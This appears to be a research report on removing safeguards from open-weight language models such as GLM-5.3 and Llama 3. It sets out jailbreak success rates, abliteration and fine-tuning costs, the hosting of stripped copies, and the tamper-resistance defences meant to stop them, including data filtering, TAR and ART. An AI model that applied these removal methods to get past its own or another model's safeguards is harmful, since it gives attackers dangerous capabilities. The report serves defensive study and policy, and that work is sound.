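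Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on more realistic jobs. One researcher had it work on a popular browser for a day, supervising it for less than an hour in total. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human help. That session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for and when to step in, so a beginner would probably achieve less in the same time.

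Irregular's scenarios were based on real incidents and required the model to plan an attack, carry it through several dependent steps and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, it had used memorized knowledge of the original code. ExploitBench also uses known flaws in open-source software, so memorization may have raised the scores there too. Closed models also use memorized code, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute scores.

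On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed a similar improvement.

### Weak safeguards and removed safeguards

Anthropic says that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", and that simple techniques got past the ones it had between 64% and 100% of the time. The 64% figure is for the model as Z.ai published it, and the 100% figure is for a version that Anthropic had altered.

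GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic tested three ways around this, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. A false cover story, which is an ordinary jailbreak, succeeded 64% of the time. Interfering with the model's reasoning as it worked raised the figure to 92%. Neither method changes the weights, but a provider can prevent the second by limiting what users may send. Abliteration, which does change the weights, succeeded every time.

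Much of the protection was therefore missing for an attacker willing to make a little effort, even before anyone edited the weights. Irregular's evaluation supports this, since the official release refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. However, those scenarios ran in simulated networks, and a model may well treat an exercise differently from an explicit request to attack a power station. CAISI had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed people to develop attacks, and that someone running the model themselves could get around the remaining safeguards.

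Removing the safeguards made a much bigger difference to plain requests. The original refused over 90% of clearly harmful ones, while Anthropic's stripped copy refused between 2% and 12%. The copy's score on science questions didn't fall. People who don't know how to write a cover story gain a lot from the removal, as does anyone running many automated attacks who can't have the model refuse a third of the requests. The removal presumably didn't improve the model's hacking skill, which the original already had.

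Anthropic also reports that these attacks didn't succeed against Claude, but only the cover story compared the two companies' training. The other two methods couldn't be used on Claude because Anthropic doesn't let customers change the model's reasoning or weights. Abliteration might also work on Claude if somebody stole its weights, and the study has no evidence to the contrary.

The alteration took Anthropic about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. In a footnote, the company estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. These figures give a better basis for guessing the cost of removing the safeguards from K3, which has 3.7 times as many weights. If the cost rises in proportion, an experienced team would pay about $4,500 and a new one about $16,000. The $4,500 figure is close to the $5,600 that the Kimi K2 study suggested.

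The hours are also a rough check on the dates. A server with eight processors would take just over three days to complete 600 processor-hours of work, which fits Abliteration's work between 28 and 31 August. Producing a copy in one day would take 25 processors. The person behind the 29 August copy could have rented that many, or started on the 25th, if the files did appear that day. It seems at least as likely that they used a cruder method than Anthropic's, in which case the copy may refuse more often or have lost some ability.

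### Selling and hosting the stripped model

Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no". It told Gizmodo that its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but it promotes the GLM-5.3 version for offensive hacking and for testing other AI systems. The company says on its website that removing the refusals left the model's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, and Anthropic's science scores make this claim plausible. It seems to be targeting developers who are tired of mainstream models refusing harmless questions. Many had complained about this when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.

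Few people have the hardware to run the stripped model themselves. Vonk points out that the weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, and even KIberblick's minimum is 217 GB. Abliteration's paying customers do not need that hardware. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an AI investor and podcast host, called this a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in such services. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

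In early October, about five weeks after the weights came out, Hugging Face removed a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The site's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. But according to Stokel-Walker, the same maker still had another stripped copy on the site in November, available to users who accepted some conditions. A second maker offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the first copy.

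Hugging Face seems more likely to be reacting to individual cases than applying a settled rule. Someone may have complained about the name of the version that was taken down, but that wouldn't explain why the second maker's version stayed up, since its description is just as explicit. A rule about what a model is designed for is easy to apply when the maker states the purpose in the name or description, but a maker can avoid the rule by using less explicit wording.

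Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the stripped model to everybody. Stripping GLM-5.3 takes at least $1,200 and some expertise, which is more than most models require. Taking down stripped copies may therefore achieve a little more here than for a model that anyone can strip in ten minutes, if the site takes down all of them.

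### The case for publishing it anyway

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. The company wrote that a world whose software is open to attack "must also have an open shield." It argued that a few closed providers shouldn't control the best defensive tools, and that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need them too. At launch, it began a programme to audit selected open-source projects. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

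The best example on its side comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company's network. Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' guardrails interfered because the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack material. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Boudier advises other security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it.

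That is a drawback of strict safeguards, and it hurt people who were under attack at the time. But GLM-5.2, which was already public, was good enough for the job. The incident supports defenders having some capable open model, but is weaker evidence that they needed a stronger one. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is only moderately better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% against 77.2% on a test called CyberGym. Its score for turning flaws into working attacks more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Criminals need this second ability most, though defenders also use working attacks to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which to fix first.

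Restricted access can also help defenders. Anthropic says that the partners who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models reached everyone else. This figure can't be compared directly with Z.ai's 2,400, because the two companies may count differently. Z.ai's complaint that such programmes leave out small teams is still valid, and its own trusted-access scheme also left them out for two weeks.

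Even Anthropic accepts in its study that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

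## Safeguards designed to survive modification

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals would cost an experienced team about $1,200, and doing the same to most models costs far less. Several research groups have tried to raise that cost with safeguards designed to stay in place when someone changes the weights. Some filter the training data, while others modify the finished model so that later training or editing has less effect. The evidence for filtering is stronger, though nearly all of it comes from small models.

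### Filtering the training data

AISI's finding that filtering works more than ten times as well as later defences comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary text, and the others learned from text with most of the material on hazardous biology removed. The models were otherwise alike, so the comparison is cleaner than the one OpenAI could make with gpt-oss.

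The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for words from a list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selects which of the rest to discard. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

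In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of training and 9% in the final part, including many harmless ones about biology. A looser version used the classifier in the final part and discarded about 5% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to biological weapons but isn't itself dangerous. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers made two stricter versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. The other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched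 the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same hazardous-biology documents that had supplied the word list, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.) The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a rival defence that the researchers had added after training, so filtering is less likely to be undone by accident.

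The 10,000-step attacks were inexpensive, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, or roughly $110 at the hourly price calculated from Volkov's Llama 3 figures. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP question sets and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This estimate is rough. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions that part of the $200,000 paid for, but truly dangerous material may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless documents in the study.

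It is also unclear how well the result applies to leading models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and those models were trained only until they could answer half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions. Casper and colleagues point out that language models can sometimes infer facts from scattered hints in their training data, and that nobody knows whether larger models need more thorough filtering. The team that built the filter also produced the resistance figures, and a stronger attack might have worked.

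O'Brien and colleagues also studied why filtering does little against general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested another group's models, whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that only a few documents can teach a model precise facts, whereas rudeness or willingness to comply requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering could make a model less able to help with a biological weapon but would do little about fraud, harassment or extremist propaganda, which require no rare knowledge.

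### When the user supplies the missing information

A model trained without material on a subject can still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they received the relevant abstract with each question.

The researchers had some success against this with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But because the training is applied to a finished model, fine-tuning can undo it. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

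How much this gap matters depends on what the user is missing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool offers limited uplift, because the user could do the same search. That is fair for questions whose answers appear in an abstract, but less convincing for a long project, where the user may not know what to look for or how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues note that experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that knows no biology may also search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would show more about the value of filtering than more multiple-choice questions would.

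### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training is meant for a model that already has the dangerous ability. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack will achieve less next time. In simplified notation, the method looks for the weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

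*a* · E[ *H*( attack(*w*) ) ] + *b* · *R*(*w*)

- attack(*w*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, which is a short run of harmful fine-tuning that starts from *w*.
- *H* is a score for the harmful ability of the attacked copy. Ordinary safety training would apply such a score to *w* itself, before any attack.
- E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack, so that the model doesn't become resistant to only one.
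- *R* is a penalty for lost usefulness. It combines the model's errors in predicting harmless text with how far its internal activity on that text has moved from where it started.
- *a* and *b* set the balance. A higher *a* favours resistance, and a higher *b* favours usefulness.

Without *R*, the developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the model with random numbers.

The results depended heavily on the choice of *H*. When the researchers tried to make the attacked copy as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text, the model learned to make its errors enormous during the first few steps of an attack, but the simulated attacker then recovered quickly. An *H* that favours uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words, worked better and eventually held back the attacker throughout the simulated run. For refusals, they used a different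 *H*, which compares how strongly the attacked copy prefers a harmful answer to a refusal.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks, most of which used 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives scores on WMDP questions, where random guessing scores 25%, and on a general-knowledge test that leaves out the restricted subject.

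| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | After attacks, best rival method | After attacks, TAR | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge much lower than rival methods, but it also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model that has to compete with other free ones. TAR also did worse against some kinds of attack that its training hadn't simulated.

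The result for refusals was weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with about 64% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. Its score on a test of conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Most stripped models have had their refusals removed, so this modest gain is more relevant to the record of removals than the results in the table are.

### Unlearning and spreading refusal

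Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject, often by scrambling its internal activity when it reads hazardous text. It works well until someone attacks the model. The best rival method for biology in the table was an unlearning method that cut the biology score to 29.9%, but the attacks brought the score back up to 61.3%. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it.

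O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous-biology documents with errors, then added the altered documents to the final part of training. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and the filtered models' scores often went up. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Other groups have tried to protect refusals against abliteration. If refusal depends on many parts of the model instead of mostly on one feature, removing that feature should do less damage. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several such defences. In one, developers train a model to refuse even when the usual refusal feature is missing. This cut abliteration's success rate on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 from 53% to 10%. Another spreads the refusal signal over more of the model's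 answer. Abliteration then lowered refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. A third plants decoys to mislead the tool that searches for the feature, which cut the success rate of one Heretic attack from 88.7% to 18%.

These effects are large, but most of the defences target methods that look for a particular feature. Heretic's newer default method doesn't look for one, and Young warns that these defences may lose value as removal tools change. A defence against abliteration may also do nothing against fine-tuning. *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), included a Llama 3 model trained against simulated removal of the refusal feature. Other attacks still made that model highly compliant.

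### What happened when other people tested the defences

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they had tested only one fixed order of the training examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, data and code but randomised the order, and the defence failed with some orders. TAR also failed in some runs when only the random element changed.

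According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper, which cites Qi and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across defences in their review. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best defences last for only several hundred steps.

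In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, with about 40 variants of each attack. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. Every model, including five with added defences, scored at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful. The TAR defence lowered that score by 0.12, but the model with TAR got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, but some came from answers in the wrong format.

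The defences did better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack with shorter fine-tuning and very little harmful data. A defence called Booster, which they had tuned for that attack, cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama 3 model, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. The full-strength attack still defeated Booster on both models. A defence like this might protect a company that fine-tunes a model carelessly, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

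All of these tests relied mainly on fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested abliteration on models defended only against fine-tuning. One of the defences, SEAM, is supposed to make a model lose its general ability if someone trains it to be harmful. Abliteration doesn't trigger this loss because it involves no such training. The paper also proposed a defence called ART, which simulates abliteration as TAR simulates fine-tuning. The table shows how often attacks got harmful answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

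| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best protection overall, but each attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. In a smaller model, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%.

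For the abliteration figures, Kuo and colleagues counted a question as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer, whereas a stripped model that people download is normally one version. In another experiment, they reported results for a single version chosen in advance, which succeeded on 58% of questions against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. Even with all 96 versions, abliteration succeeded against TAR on only 26% of questions in that experiment, compared with 83% in the table, although the base model and the questions were the same. The difference presumably comes from how the researchers trained the defended copies. It suggests that a developer who publishes a TAR model can't assume it will be as resistant as someone else's.

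*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the objection by arguing that people who run a model on their own machines may not need to change its weights, since they can more easily manipulate its prompts or internal activity. A defence could therefore do well in every fine-tuning test and still make little difference to what a user can get from the model.

### Whether newer models resist better

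Young compared five pairs of older and newer models in November 2026 and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove. Improved safety training could make removal harder even when developers announce no special defence.

Other comparisons don't show a steady trend either. Hossain and colleagues tested whether the training that follows the main run, including refusal training, makes a model more resistant to tampering. After attacks, the fully trained versions were slightly less harmful than the base models in the Qwen3 family but slightly more harmful in the Llama 3 family, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, in which a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93 on the harmfulness scale and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. This agrees with the Kimi K2 study's finding that size is a poor guide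 to resistance.

### Resistance as a cost

When an attack on a model fails, the defence may be strong, or the attacker may have been unlucky or made poor choices. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail and may conclude that the model is safe. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 40 times has a chance of over 98%. With an open-weight model, nobody else can see the failures or block the next attempt.

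A successful attack is much better evidence, since it proves that removal is possible with that amount of effort. But the defence may still have made removal harder. Qi and colleagues suggest rating defences the way testers rate safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open it, but a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

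A testable claim about a language model's resistance to tampering would include who the attacker was, what data and computing power they had, how many attempts they made and how useful the model still was afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* comes close, reporting substantial resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Other researchers can check that result and try to beat it. A label such as "tamper-resistant" is of little use to them, or to a regulator whose rules require a test of tamper resistance.

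The number of steps needed to remove a safeguard isn't enough to judge its strength, because each step takes little compute. The usefulness of the resulting model also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that some attacks made models look extremely harmful while destroying most of their ability. When they maximised harmful answers and ignored usefulness, one Qwen3 model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

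A test that measures a model only before and after an attack can also hide how the protection failed. *TamperTest*, another set of tests from 2026, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score. Two models that end up equally harmful would get different scores if one lost its protection immediately and the other only near the end, a difference that affects how much an attacker has to spend.

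For open-weight models, only the first person to remove a safeguard has to pay the full cost. If restoring dangerous biology knowledge to a filtered model took $50,000 worth of data, the price would deter nearly every hobbyist but not a well-funded group. If that group then published the altered model, hobbyists could download it for free.

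## Comparing the cases and forecasting the next interval

A forecast of how long the next model's safeguards will last has to start from past removals, but for most releases nobody has recorded when the first copy without safeguards appeared. In the table, "by" marks the earliest date such a copy is known to have existed, so the true interval may be much shorter.

| Model | Weights public | Safeguard | First public stripped copy | Interval | Method | Evidence |
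|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 22 Aug 2022 | Separate filter | Not applicable | None | Switching off the filter | Good |
| LLaMA | 3 Mar 2023 (leak) | None | Not applicable | None | None needed | Good |
| Llama 2-Chat | Jul 2023 | Refusal training | By Jan 2024 | Under 6 months | Unknown | Weak: copy may come from the base model |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | Apr 2024 | Refusal training | About 20 days later | 20 days or less | Abliteration | Fair: one report |
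| OLMo-2-32B | Mar 2025 | Refusal training | None from third parties by Nov 2026 | About 20 months or more | None | Fair: one search |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Refusal training | By mid-2026 | Under about a year | Unknown | Copies tested but not dated |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 Aug 2025 | Refusal training, filtered data | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 day | Abliteration | Fair: dated page, no test |
| Gemma 4 | 2 Apr 2026 | Refusal training | By Nov 2026 | Unknown (90 minutes claimed) | Abliteration | Weak: toolmaker's word |
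| Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | Refusal training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | Refusal training | By Nov 2026 | About 3 months or less | Abliteration | Copies tested but not dated |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 Aug 2026 | Refusal training | 29 Aug 2026 | 1 day (6 at most) | Unknown | Fair: dated page, no test |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised by 4 Nov 2026 | Refusal training, reduced hacking ability | By 11 Nov 2026 | 16 days at most | Unknown | Weak: an advertisement |

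Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, is in the table because Young tested two public stripped copies of it.

Llama 3, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.3 are the only cases with a known date for a copy modified to remove safeguards. Those copies appeared 20 days, one day and one day after release. These intervals aren't directly comparable, because the Llama 3 interval ends with a copy that Volkov considered high quality, while the other two end with the first known listing, and nobody has published a test of either of those copies. If someone posted a crude Llama 3 copy in the first week, much of the apparent sharp fall after 2024 would disappear.

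### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The biggest change since 2024 is that Heretic made expertise largely unnecessary, and users adopted it almost at once. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October 2025 and 132 from November, 55.5% of that month's new stripped models. Heretic's users have posted an average of 4.6 models each, versus 2.1 for people who fine-tune on examples without refusals.

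The number of accounts that had posted a stripped model rose by about two-thirds after Heretic came out, but that count is cumulative, so it would have risen somewhat anyway. It also leaves out everyone who could now strip a model but hasn't, which must be a far larger group.

Working time had fallen to minutes by 2024 and then levelled off. Young's tests in late 2026 used one data-centre processor and models of 22 to 32 billion weights. An automated search for a good edit took a median of 18 minutes with older kinds of abliteration and 81 minutes with Heretic's newer default. These times are no real improvement on the 45 minutes Volkov needed for a model more than twice the size. The comparison is loose because the search automates some of the trial and error that a specialist used to do by hand, so the saving since 2024 has mostly been in human effort.

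Young's times also provide a rough check on Weidmann's claim about Gemma 4. A full search with the newer method would have taken most of the 90 minutes, leaving little time for the download, unless Weidmann used an older method, a shorter search or one of the smaller Gemma models.

Developers still rely mainly on refusal training. No tool has eliminated the wait for somebody to decide that a model is worth stripping. The evidence hasn't improved much either. Four years after Stable Diffusion, people still rarely publish both the date of a stripped copy and an independent test of it.

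### Why the known cases may mislead

A removal that takes 90 minutes is more likely to make the news than one that takes three months. The newsletter AI Fire even repeated Weidmann's unconfirmed claim as fact. A small company's model whose refusals are still intact gets almost no coverage. The best-known cases would therefore look fast even if the typical model's safeguards lasted for weeks.

People who build removal tools or sell stripped models also have a reason to report good results. The maker of one public stripped copy of Qwen3.8-27B reported that the copy refused 0 of 100 harmful requests. When Young ran the same tool twice with the same default settings, the resulting models refused 59 and 63 of 100. The maker's copy refused less often than those models, but it still refused 26.4% of the 972 harmful requests in Young's main test.

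Heretic counts refusals by looking for stock phrases near the start of each answer, and it picks the best edit using the same 100 requests it reports results for. A score produced this way tends to be too favorable, even if the maker reports it honestly.

Another public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the requests in Young's test, so the date of "the first stripped copy" could depend on which of the two counts. Most public copies seem to work. The eight that Young tested, made from five models, refused 6.4% of requests on average. But these copies were available in November 2026 and were not necessarily the first, which may have been worse. Young also repeated the same searches on two small models with a different random starting point, and the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. An early copy may therefore work poorly just by chance,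 and its maker can try again the next day.

A copy can also be less harmful than its low refusal rate suggests. When Young's edited models did not refuse, a second automatic judge rated about a quarter of their answers as not harmful.

Relying on the date a Hugging Face page was created can make the interval look too long or too short. Google created the page for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on 11 March 2026 but didn't make it public until 2 April, so treating the creation date as the release date would add 22 days to the interval. For a stripped copy, using the creation date can make the interval look too short, because the copy's maker may create the page before uploading a working file.

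Pages for stripped models also disappear. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped in July 2026, and the site has since taken down at least one. If the first stripped copy of a model is gone, a later search will find the second and overstate the interval between release and stripping. Private copies have the same effect because searches miss them. These errors partly offset the bias towards fast cases, but nobody knows by how much.

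### OLMo-2-32B and the models nobody strips

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released OLMo-2-32B in March 2025. In November 2026, about 20 months later, Young looked for public copies of the study's ten models with the safeguards removed, and found copies made by other people for every model except OLMo-2-32B. On a chart of removal intervals, OLMo-2-32B would look like the most robust model.

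It isn't robust. Young's best edit cut its refusals from 83.2% to 3.6%, one of the lowest rates in the study.

Statisticians call an observation like this censored, meaning that the study ended before the event happened, so we know only the minimum time the event took. OLMo-2-32B shows that a model can go about 20 months without anyone else posting a stripped copy, but it doesn't show that removing the safeguards is hard. A removal interval is the wait until a capable person tries, plus the time that person needs. Young's searches suggest that the work takes minutes or hours, so nearly all of the 20 months was waiting.

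Olmo-3.1-32B, the model's successor, came out in December 2025. The kind of edit that had worked best on the older model left the new one refusing 65% of harmful requests, yet somebody had already posted a stripped copy that refused only 0.7%. The older model had no public stripped copy, even though it was easier to strip by this method. Lack of interest explains the missing copy much better than resistance to stripping does.

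Young then posted five versions of OLMo-2-32B with the safeguards removed, which anyone with a Hugging Face account can get by agreeing to share their contact details. This technically ended the removal interval, but it doesn't show how long the safeguards would have lasted if nobody had chosen the model for a study.

Leaving out obscure models whose safeguards no one has tried to remove would make fast removal look universal, while counting them as resistant would wrongly credit their refusal training. There may be many such models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023, the numbers of open-weight models and of developers releasing them have grown faster than those for closed models. The people who remove safeguards can attend to only so many models, even with automated tools, and 22 accounts made 31% of the original stripped models that 10a Labs found.

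### How much a run of fast removals proves

Suppose that people stripped every one of *n* comparable releases within a week. Some share *p* of all such releases might still last longer, and the sample might have missed them by chance. If the releases are independent, the chance of seeing no exception among *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

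(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After six fast removals in a row, the upper bound on the share of releases whose safeguards last more than a week is 39%. After ten it is 26%, so the results are still compatible with safeguards lasting that long in about one release in four. It would take 59 fast removals in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

The bound is cautious. For a best guess, a forecaster could start by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. After *n* fast removals, the chance that the next release's safeguards last longer than a week is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about 13% after six removals and 8% after ten.

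The actual record is weaker than either example. Only two releases, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.3, have a copy dated to within a week of release, which gives a bound of 78%. The count rises to four and the bound falls to 53% if we accept Weidmann's claim about Gemma 4 and assume that the advertised K3.1 Pro copy worked and that Moonshot published the weights on the last promised day. Llama 3 may be an exception, since the copy that Volkov dated took 20 days.

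The bound is weakened further because the formula treats releases as independent, but the same few specialists and tools account for many of the removals. If one program removes the safeguards from ten similar models, that is good evidence that it works on models of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a model with a different design. The run could also end abruptly if a prolific specialist quit or a hosting site changed its rules.

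Survey researchers handle a similar problem by converting related observations into a smaller number of independent ones, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between them. Nobody has measured the correlation between releases, but if it were 0.3, for illustration, ten releases would count as 2.7 and the bound would rise from 26% to about 67%. With a correlation of 1, they would count as one and the bound would be 95%.

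Corrections of this kind don't help if someone chose the cases because their safeguards were removed quickly. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing cases beforehand, for example by listing the next 60 open-weight releases above some level of popularity and checking daily for copies with the safeguards stripped. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for every model: the announcement, hosted access, publication of the weights, and when particular groups of users can run it. Also recording the dates of the first stripped copy and the first independent test would give forecasters most of the data they now lack.

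### Forecasts for three kinds of release

The probabilities below are judgements, not results of the formula, because there are so few dated cases. They assume a release in the next few months. A copy counts as working if it refuses fewer than one in five plainly harmful requests.

Popular small models are the easiest to forecast. If a well-known developer releases one with fewer than about 35 billion weights and ordinary refusal training, the chance of a working public copy with its safeguards removed is about 75% within a day and 95% within a week. These estimates are higher than the dated cases alone would justify because demand is strongest for small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of everything 10a Labs found, and many people own a computer that can run them.

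Makers can also switch methods when one fails. In Young's tests, an older kind of abliteration had no effect on the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, which still refused about 90% of harmful requests, but Heretic's newer default cut that to 0.6%. An unusual internal design might delay removal by some days until toolmakers support it. For example, one removal toolkit didn't support Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that mixes two kinds of internal component. A defence that had survived both fine-tuning and abliteration by outside testers would lower the forecast much more, as would a lack of interest in the model. For a model that attracts as little interest as OLMo-2-32B, the chance of a copy within a week is probably well below half.

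For a model with more than a trillion weights, the chance that a working copy without safeguards is public is perhaps 60% within a week of release and 85% within a month. A stripped copy of GLM-5.3, which is somewhat smaller, apparently appeared after a day, and somebody was advertising a stripped K3.1 Pro within about two weeks. But the date for K3 itself is unknown, and few people can check whether a copy that large works. The chance that anyone publishes an independent test of a downloadable copy within a month is much lower, perhaps 20%. Even for GLM-5.3, the first published measurements appeared after 32 days and came from a copy that Anthropic had made.

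Commercial demand could make the date a stripped model is published a less reliable guide to when its safeguards were removed. A company that sells access to stripped models, as Abliteration does with GLM-5.3, has a reason to keep its altered weights private. If more companies do this, public copies of the largest models may take longer to appear, even as paying customers get stripped models sooner. Cheaper memory, or a smaller version released on the same day, would bring the forecast for large models closer to the one for small models.

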